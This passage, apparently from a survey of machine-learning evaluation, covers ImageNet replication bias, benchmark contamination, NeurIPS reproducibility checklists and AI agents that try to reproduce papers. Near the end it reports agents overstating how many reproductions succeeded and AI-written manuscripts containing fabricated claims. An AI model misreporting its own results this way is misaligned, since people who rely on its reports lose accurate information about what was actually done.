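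| ImageNet: PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

On a more lenient measure, which accepts an answer if the correct label is among a model's five best guesses, the top model's accuracy fell from 96 to 90 percent on the new ImageNet test set. The winner of the 2013 ImageNet competition had scored 89 percent on this measure, so the drop equalled about five years of progress.

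Yet the rankings hardly changed, and a straight line predicted the new ImageNet scores well:

$$\text{new} = 1.11 \times \text{old} - 20.2$$

For ResNet-152, the formula gives 1.11 × 78.3 − 20.2 = 66.7 percent, and the measured score was 67.0. The slope means that a model that scored one point higher on the old images tended to score 1.11 points higher on the new ones. On CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.69. If adaptive overfitting were growing, the slope would be below 1, because part of each later gain would exist only on the old images.

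The study could have missed adaptive overfitting if reuse of the test images had inflated every model's score by about the same amount, because this would not have changed the slope or the rankings. To check this, researchers would need a second test set that the original creators had split off at random and kept hidden for years. Recht and colleagues knew of no such test set for either dataset.

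### Selection frequency

They therefore suspected that the distribution gap was the main cause, and for ImageNet they could test how much the choice of pictures mattered. They defined an image's selection frequency as the share of workers who selected it for its class. If eight of ten workers pick a photograph as a goldfish, its selection frequency is 0.8. They also mixed original ImageNet pictures into the workers' grids, and these had an average selection frequency of 0.71.

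They then built three test sets from the same Flickr candidates. For the main one, MatchedFrequency, they matched the distribution of selection frequencies in each original class. If 40 percent of the original goldfish pictures had frequencies between 0.6 and 0.8, they chose four of the ten new goldfish pictures from that range.

| Sampling strategy | Images chosen for each class | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
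|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | Same spread of frequencies as the originals | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Threshold0.7 | Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| TopImages | The ten highest frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The researchers checked all three sets by hand and removed wrongly labeled images, but average accuracy still varied across the sets by about 14 percentage points, roughly the gap between the weakest and strongest convolutional networks (the standard type for images) designed after AlexNet. A claim that a model has reached "human-level" accuracy on ImageNet therefore depends heavily on how the images were chosen. In an initial check on CIFAR-10, people did about as well on the new images as on the old ones, which suggests that the new images were harder only for the models.

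The images in the matched set had a slightly higher average selection frequency than the originals, so they should have been about as easy, yet models did almost 12 points worse on them.

### How noise biased the matching

A year later, *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explained most of the drop in accuracy. The team included Steinhardt, who co-wrote "Troubling Trends", and all four researchers who ran the batch normalization experiment.

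Only about ten workers had judged each image, so its measured selection frequency could differ from the true one, meaning the share of workers who would select it if a very large number judged it. The original ImageNet pictures had also passed a quality filter years earlier, while most Flickr candidates were less clear. Together these two facts cause a bias, as a simplified example shows.

Suppose that 90 percent of all workers would select a clear picture and 60 percent would select a doubtful one. Suppose also that 80 percent of ImageNet pictures are clear, compared with 20 percent of the Flickr candidates. Now take one picture from each source that exactly eight of ten workers selected. A clear picture gets eight votes with probability 0.194, and a doubtful one with probability 0.121. The probability that the ImageNet picture is clear is therefore

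$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.194}{0.8 \times 0.194 + 0.2 \times 0.121} \approx 0.87$$

For the Flickr picture, the same calculation gives about 0.29. The expected true selection frequencies are 0.86 for the ImageNet picture and 0.69 for the Flickr picture, although both had a measured frequency of 0.8. Matching on the measured value therefore tends to pair an ImageNet picture with a harder Flickr picture, even though the measurements are unbiased.

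Using more workers per image reduces the problem. In a simple model by Engstrom and colleagues, the true frequencies among the candidates follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. With $n$ workers per image, a share $n/(n+\alpha+\beta)$ of the matched set has the intended distribution, and the rest has the distribution of the unfiltered candidates. If $\alpha = \beta = 2$, the unfiltered share is 29 percent with ten workers and 9 percent with 40.

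Recht and colleagues could not detect the bias in their averages because they computed them from the same votes they used to choose the pictures. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping many fair coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time. The chosen coins look rigged based on the recorded flips, and only flipping them again would show that they are fair.

The team ran a new round of voting, with 40 workers per image. The original pictures now averaged 85.2 percent and the matched new ones 80.7 percent, so the new pictures went from a lead of about two points to a deficit of almost five. Both averages were higher than before, probably because the team paid workers more and screened them. To rule out these changes as the cause of the deficit, the team also reanalysed the 2019 votes. When they matched with five votes per image instead of ten, the accuracy gap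 grew from 12 points to 14, as the noise explanation predicts.

They then estimated how models would have scored if the new pictures had truly matched the old ones. Reweighting the pictures by the new votes cut the average gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. Because forty votes contain some noise, they applied the jackknife, a standard correction that recalculates an estimate with one observation left out at a time, which reduced the gap to 4.6 points. A full statistical model of the noise gave 3.6 points, with an uncertainty of 1.5. Distribution shift, adaptive overfitting or further bias could explain the remaining gap. For instance, the statistical model does not account for some workers selecting more pictures than others regardless of what they are shown.

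The correction also weakened one of the original arguments. The ImageNet slope fell to 1.01, with a 95 percent interval of plus or minus 0.09, so it no longer showed that later models gained more on the new pictures. The data are compatible with a slope slightly below 1, which would mean mild adaptive overfitting, but not with a plateau. Gains on the old pictures still carried over about one for one, so years of competition had produced real progress even though the exact scores were fragile.

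### Why years of reuse did little damage

Recht and colleagues suggested two reasons why adaptive overfitting had been so weak, but had no evidence to favor either. The first is that researchers may react only to convincing improvements, which would limit how much they learn about the test data. The Ladder, a competition scheme by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt, limits what competitors learn in the same way, by changing the leaderboard only when a submission clearly beats the previous best. The second is that ordinary training produces a narrow range of models, so there are fewer chances of finding one that suits the test images by luck. Mania, Miller and colleagues supported the second explanation in 2019, when they found that ImageNet models largely agree in their predictions and proved that such similarity limits overfitting.

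*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) tested this forbidden practice directly by training 36,000 models on five small benchmarks, including CIFAR-10. Each run tried 30 random settings and compared the one that did best on a separate validation set with the one that did best on the test set. On CIFAR-10, choosing by the test set gained nothing in 48 percent of runs, nearly always because both methods picked the same model. For most models, the average gain over all runs was smaller than the normal variation between runs, and rankings barely changed if everybody tuned on the test set. But a model tuned on the test set still had an unfair advantage over one tuned on validation data. Thirty trials also only weakly approximate a whole field's tuning over ten years, so the experiment complements the ImageNet study but cannot replace it.

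Hardt has since defended benchmarks mainly on the grounds that model rankings are stable. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems announcing his book of the same name, he accepts most of the usual criticisms and calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Researchers put test sets on the internet against statisticians' advice to lock them away, but model rankings still carried over to other datasets, although accuracy figures did not. For his strongest example, *ImageNot* (2024), Salaudeen and Hardt built a dataset as large as ImageNet and as different from it as possible, trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, and got the same ranking.

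In a 2023 blog post, which *train test split* (2025) summarizes, Recht also defended the test set as a tool for comparing models. He is much more doubtful about its use for chatbots and coding agents. In a later post, he argued that people judge coding agents by their own experience and will ultimately decide by what they pay for, and that "no leaderboard will help us do that." He offered no measurements there to support this opinion.

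### Choosing prompts on the test questions

Hardt himself doubts that the ImageNet result extends to language models, partly because developers now rank them on many tasks at once. Adding a weak model to such a ranking can change the order of the top models. The Ladder explanation is also weaker here, because a model can set a new record under one weighting of the tasks but not another, and each record reveals something about the test data. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, showed that an attacker can exploit this on real language-model benchmarks, but left open how often it affects ordinary development.

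People also fit tests by searching for the prompt that gets the best score from a fixed model. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, studied eleven models on mathematics and law questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Picking the best prompt on a set of questions and reporting its score on those same questions gave results that were on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above a reference score. The researchers also checked how often each method correctly showed whether tuning had helped. For mathematics prompts found by random search, this one was right in only 21 of 44 cases. Repeatedly picking the best prompt on one part of the questions and scoring it on the rest was right in 29. The researchers' own method, which also splits the questions repeatedly but gives every shortlisted prompt a weight that is larger for better scores, was right in 42. But they built the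 reference using the same weighting rule, so the comparison favors their method, and part of the difference reflects the rule rather than overfitting.

### Test questions in the training data

Contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data, is a more serious threat. ImageNet researchers knew what their models had trained on, but language models learn from huge collections of web text, which may include published benchmarks and their answers. In the terms of the 2019 study, contamination is an extreme adaptivity gap. Its size depends on what each developer happened to collect, so it need not grow steadily from older models to newer ones. Comparing many models therefore separates the causes less neatly, and a worse model can outscore a better one because it has seen more of the test. Hardt proposes training every model on the same practice material for a task before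 comparing them.

The closest counterpart to the ImageNet study is *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), which compares scores on the popular GSM8k test with scores on GSM1k, a rebuilt version. The largest drop was 8.0 points, for a small model called Yi-6B-Chat, and Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct fell from 75.2 to 69.0 percent. Eleven models that lost between 4.3 and 8.0 points kept the same order except for one neighbouring pair. This resembles the ImageNet result, but all eleven had large drops, and a model that lost nothing could have overtaken several of them. A lower score on a rebuilt test also doesn't alone show whether a model had memorized the old questions or the new ones were harder for it.

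Researchers can measure the effect of contamination more directly by deliberately adding test questions to the training data. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) trained small language models on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of a mathematics test. Scores rose sharply at around 100 copies, and larger models benefited more, but further training on fresh text reduced the gain. *Gaperon* (2025), which introduced a family of English and French models, also trained some versions on benchmark questions. Their scores rose less than expected, and the paper suggests that the other training text limited memorization. A leaked test may therefore add little to a model's score if it appears only a few times in a very large training set.

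Some leaks have nevertheless been large enough to change rankings. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) checked 20 benchmarks and found that some publicly available models could recite complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. When the researchers gave no credit for those questions, some scores fell substantially and the ranking changed. The penalty is harsh, since a model might have solved some of the leaked questions anyway, but it shows that the ranking can depend on how researchers treat them.

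Programming tests have the same problem. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects, according to a page of the same name by Epoch AI, an independent research group. A model receives the code and a description of a real problem, and automatic tests check its fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, which it had created in 2024.

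OpenAI used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. All three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Another model, while working on a task, recalled the name of a setting that the hidden tests required but that was missing from the task description. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training, though it did not estimate how many points this added.

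OpenAI also found faults in the benchmark itself. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier model had not solved consistently, and 59.4 percent had serious flaws, such as tests that rejected correct fixes. Because OpenAI had picked the troublesome tasks, this share does not apply to the whole benchmark. Still, about 82 of the 500 tasks were flawed, and if all of them were impossible without inside knowledge, a model without that knowledge could score no higher than about 84 percent. The best published score was already 80.9 percent. OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which it found less contamination and no model that could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

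## Checklists, shared code and reproduction challenges

Most of the studies described so far were the work of small groups that chose their own targets. In 2019 NeurIPS tried to change the habits of all its authors with a reproducibility program, which included a policy on sharing code, a public challenge to reproduce accepted papers, and a checklist for authors. Rahimi had considered the field already reproducible, but the program's organisers thought that researchers too often failed to reproduce each other's results. As evidence, *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) cited the comparisons by Henderson, Lucic, Melis and their co-authors. Joelle Pineau had also worked on Henderson's study of reinforcement learning.

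### The 2019 program

The code policy covered papers that presented experiments with a new algorithm. NeurIPS expected, but did not require, authors to release their code by the deadline for the final versions of accepted papers. Authors could submit a reimplementation instead of the code they had originally run. They could also leave out private data, or parts that needed unusual hardware or commercial software, if they explained why.

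Volunteers in the challenge claimed 173 papers, about 12 percent of the 1,427 that NeurIPS had accepted. The volunteers came from 73 institutions, and participation was highest where a professor had made the challenge a course project. The organisers did not publish a success rate because most of the reports were too detailed and qualified to reduce to a single score.

Authors had to fill in the checklist when they submitted a paper and again for the final version, answering "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to each item. For algorithms, they stated whether the paper included a clear description, an analysis of complexity and a link to the code. For theorems, they stated whether it included the assumptions and a complete proof. The longest part, on experiments, covered how they had collected and divided the data, which hyperparameters they had tried and how they had chosen among them, the number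 of runs, error bars, and the computers they had used.

These items overlap only partly with the standards in "Winner's Curse?". Authors had to report their tuning, but they did not have to say whether they had tuned the baseline as carefully as their own method or run an ablation study. They could therefore answer "yes" to every item and still attribute their method's improvement to the wrong cause.

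The share of accepted papers with code rose from less than half in 2018 to 74.4 percent in 2019, according to authors' checklist answers. The policy may not explain the whole increase, since ICML reached 67 percent the same year by encouraging authors to submit code. Reviewers reported that code was available in 5,298 cases, looked at it in 2,255 and found it useful in 1,315.

The answers about statistics were odder. Researchers said they had clearly defined their measures in 87 percent of submissions, yet they marked error bars "not applicable" in 36 percent. Theory papers cannot account for this, because only 9 percent of submissions had theory listed as their main subject. Results had varied greatly between runs in the study by Henderson and colleagues, so many of these researchers were probably omitting information that readers needed.

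Only 34 percent of reviewers found the checklist answers useful for evaluating a paper. Pineau and colleagues acknowledged having no "concluding evidence" that the program had improved the quality of papers.

For many checklist items, papers with a "yes" answer had a higher acceptance rate, but this does not show that the checklist improved them. Careful authors probably write better papers and have more to report, with or without a checklist. Papers also differ in topic and in what their reviewers expect. Reviewers who found the checklist useful gave higher scores, but a reviewer who likes a paper may be more likely to call its checklist useful. To isolate the checklist's effect, NeurIPS would have needed a randomly chosen group of authors who did not fill it in.

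### Raff's attempt to reproduce 255 papers

In a study published at NeurIPS in 2019, Edward Raff tried to reimplement 255 papers from their text, without consulting the original code even where it existed. He succeeded with 162 of them, or 63.5 percent. According to the position paper *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026), he counted a paper as a success if at least 75 percent of its claims held up. Reimplementing a paper from its text is a harder test than rerunning its code, because the reader has to guess whatever the paper leaves out.

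Raff reproduced 85 percent of papers when the original authors helped and 4 percent when they did not reply. Pineau and colleagues took this as a sign that machine learning might have more of a problem with reporting than with false results. If a few emails make a result reproducible, the result was sound but the paper was incomplete. But they also pointed out that authors who knew their results would hold up may have been more willing to answer. Raff could not assign helpful authors to papers at random, so his figures cannot separate the effect of their help from the quality of their work.

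### The rules in 2026

The checklist is now part of the paper, and NeurIPS requires all authors to complete it (*Main Track Handbook*, 2026). It also covers research ethics and effects on society. NeurIPS rejects papers without a checklist before review, according to a template reprinted in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026). Authors must justify each answer in a sentence or two, whereas comments were optional in 2019. Reviewers see the answers, and NeurIPS publishes them with accepted papers.

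The handbook reminds reviewers that a "no" is typically not a reason to reject a paper. *Does This Gradient Spark Joy?* (2026) reproduces the code item, under which reviewers cannot reject a paper merely because it lacks code, unless the code is central to the contribution, as with a new benchmark. This leniency is useful because harsh penalties would give authors a reason to answer dishonestly, but it also means that NeurIPS enforces disclosure much more firmly than it enforces good experiments.

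The reproduction challenge has become an official NeurIPS track for 2026. The *Call for Reproducibility Papers* (2026) requires studies to be accepted first by the journal TMLR (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*), after which the organisers check mainly that they fit the track. The organisers welcome confirmations, partial successes and failures if the original work appeared at a leading conference or journal in 2025 or later. Authors present their studies at the conference in Sydney, which opens on 6 December 2026, but the papers belong to TMLR's proceedings, not NeurIPS's.

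Main-track authors can now label a paper "Negative Results". Under the NeurIPS 2026 Reviewing Guidelines, they must analyse why the experiment did not turn out as hoped, and the result must contradict something that researchers widely believe and change how they approach an important question. Sculley and his co-authors had asked only that every paper include at least one negative result. The guidelines for ordinary papers come closer to what Rahimi and Recht wanted, because reviewers should consider new insight into existing methods "equally valuable" to a new method.

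Critical essays, which Lipton and Steinhardt had wanted conferences to publish, also have their own tracks. NeurIPS opened a position paper track in 2025, inspired by one at ICML the year before, and received 657 submissions (Engelhardt and Gorman, 2025, *Updates from the NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track*). The track returned in 2026.

### Checking the answers and the code

Pineau and colleagues did not determine how accurately authors fill in the checklist, and checked only their claims about submitting code. Among papers whose authors said they had submitted code, at least one reviewer confirmed this for 71.5 percent, though some reviewers may have missed code that was there.

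The most detailed recent audit covers a related checklist at EMNLP, a large conference on language processing, which published the forms for its accepted papers in 2025. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) analysed 73,922 answers from 3,214 papers. In the main track, 44.9 percent of the explanations for a "no" were empty or had at most ten words. In about 6 percent of checklists, the answer to a general question contradicted the answers to its follow-ups. Some authors cited a section that did not address the question, such as a "Limitations" section that discussed only technical details when the question was about the risks of their work.

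Word counts are a crude measure of effort because a short answer can be complete, as "We trained each model once" is when explaining missing error bars. The audit mostly covered the forms and only occasionally the papers behind them, so it was better suited to finding careless answers than false ones. Jinnath and Zhao also describe a 2023 study of 10,405 submissions, in which papers with more "yes" answers had higher acceptance rates and some authors gave the same answer to every question.

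NeurIPS has tried to catch such mismatches before submission. In 2024 it tested an AI assistant that compared authors' checklist answers with their papers and suggested corrections to help them improve the papers. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) describes the test.

Shared code is easier to count. Hicsonmez and his co-authors used a language model to find code links in 55,377 papers from five conferences, then downloaded the repositories and looked for training or testing code. Their counts for NeurIPS were:

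| Year | Accepted papers | Papers with code found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,334 | 897 | 38% |
| 2022 | 2,673 | 1,020 | 38% |
| 2023 | 3,218 | 1,491 | 46% |
| 2024 | 4,037 | 2,056 | 51% |
| 2025 | 5,290 | 2,608 | 49% |

The figure of 74.4 percent came from what authors reported, while the later figures count only links that still led to code and omit code uploaded only as a supplement. The difference therefore does not show that sharing collapsed after 2019. In a second count for 2025, which included supplements, *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used an automated classifier and found code for about 77 percent of a sample of 687 NeurIPS papers. The sample contained only papers that were also on the preprint server arXiv, whose authors may be more inclined to share. Most NeurIPS authors probably release some code, but there is no clear evidence that sharing has increased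 much since 2019.

Published code can still be hard to use. *More Rigorous Software Engineering Would Improve Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2025) examined repositories from three 2024 conferences and found that NeurIPS had the smallest share with a licence file, although its guidelines ask for one. In *ReproRepo*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) collected 7,553 problems that users had reported while trying to reproduce 1,149 papers from NeurIPS and ICLR. More than half were "silent wrong setup", in which the program does not crash but something about the experiment is wrong. The 1,149 papers came from a pool of 12,686, but the absence of reported problems does not show that the other papers had good code, since some may have had no users.

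Li and colleagues also tested whether AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, could spot these problems by reading the paper and code without running the code. For 89.7 percent of the ICLR 2026 papers, the best agent's first ten findings included at least one related to a problem that a user had reported. It exactly identified only 25.4 percent of the individual problems. GPT-5.5, the model behind this agent, also judged whether the findings matched the reported problems, which may have raised the agent's scores.

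Hicsonmez and his co-authors propose a check that requires less work from reviewers. Authors would submit their experiment logs, model outputs and scoring code, and a reviewer would rerun only the scoring. In a trial with five experienced reviewers, this took about five minutes for a short script and 45 to 60 minutes for a long one. The check would catch mistakes and some hidden tricks, but not forged outputs.

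### More papers, and papers written by AI

Each of these checks takes reviewers' time, and the number of papers keeps growing. NeurIPS accepted more than three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019.

Papers written with AI have added to the pressure. arXiv, where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review, now requires first-time submitters to have an endorsement. Hicsonmez and his co-authors attribute this rule to reports of dishonest papers written partly or wholly by AI, including some with invented references and some that copied genuine work.

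In the second year of the NeurIPS position paper track, authors had to write their papers substantially themselves and could use AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes. The track's chairs ran the submissions through Pangram, a commercial detector that divides a text into passages and estimates whether each contains AI-generated writing. They report in *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track* (2026) that they rejected 178 submissions, 18.4 percent of the total, without review. They asked those who submitted another 123 to prove that people had done most of the writing, for example with the document's edit history.

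On its default settings, the detector flagged every passage in 28.2 percent of the 2026 submissions, up from 8.2 percent in 2025. A flagged passage may contain some human writing, so the chairs switched to shorter passages of about 100 words before deciding. When they ran the detector on papers from a 2022 conference, held before ChatGPT's release, it flagged fewer than half of the passages in each paper. In a test on ten short texts, it never flagged proofreading or light copy-editing.

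These results are good evidence that many authors broke the rule, but weaker evidence about the quality of their arguments, since a person can check every line that a model writes. The chairs objected that reviewers cannot tell whether anyone has done so, and so end up checking the text themselves. NeurIPS has a looser policy for its main track, where authors may use any writing tool but remain responsible for errors such as invented citations.

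### AI agents that reproduce papers

AI could also do some of the work of reproducing research. In early 2025, the best agent in one test replicated 27 percent of the work in a set of machine learning papers, while people replicated 41 percent, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). Agents have since nearly mastered CORE-Bench, an easier test in which they rerun released code that is already known to work.

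Salunkhe and colleagues set a harder task with 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. For each paper they chose one result that supported its main claim, decided how close an agent had to come to it, and allotted enough computing time. The agent then had to install the software, run the experiment and report the outcome. Four agents each tried every paper once.

| What the paper's authors had released | Best agent | Results reproduced |
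|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% |
| Code and data, but no trained model | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 27% |
| No code | Muse Spark 1.2 | 15% |

Computing time was rarely the obstacle, since failed attempts used on average only 29 percent of their allowance. The most common mistake was writing the method from scratch without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. These rates understate what the best current agents can do, because Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini to save money. A failure also doesn't prove that a paper is wrong. In 76 of the 400 attempts, the agent followed the method faithfully but missed the target, and without a human attempt for comparison, nobody can tell whether the agent, chance or the paper was at fault.

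Coding agents have made reproduction possible on a much larger scale than in 2019. In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and the research site AlphaXiv asked volunteers to use these agents on papers from ICML. *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid, 2026) reports that 1,221 people examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51 percent of the papers and counted 266, or 12 percent, as fully reproduced. In 23 percent, some of which may also be among the 51 percent, an attempt contradicted or called into question at least one claim. Separate teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. Missing materials and small-scale tests also limited what the volunteers could establish, so the 12 percent is not an estimate of how many ICML papers are sound.

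Agents' reports of their own success are unreliable. In tests by Salunkhe and colleagues, agents reported 128 successful reproductions, but a separate model that inspected their logs and outputs confirmed only 73. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 successes, but the separate model found 10. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported too few, 19 compared with the 27 that the separate model found. Three human graders who scored the attempts without seeing the separate model's verdicts mostly agreed with them.

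Papers that AI systems write about their own research also contain unsupported claims. Salunkhe and colleagues describe MLReplicate, a 2026 benchmark that grades 45 manuscripts from six automated research systems. Its automated review accepted 10 of them, but human reviewers reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 59 percent of their reviews of those 10. MLReplicate does not check the experiments behind the manuscripts, so it cannot show how many of the results were sound. In another study that Salunkhe and colleagues cite, AI reviewers gave AI-written papers a score of 6.1 out of 10, while human reviewers gave the same papers 3.8.
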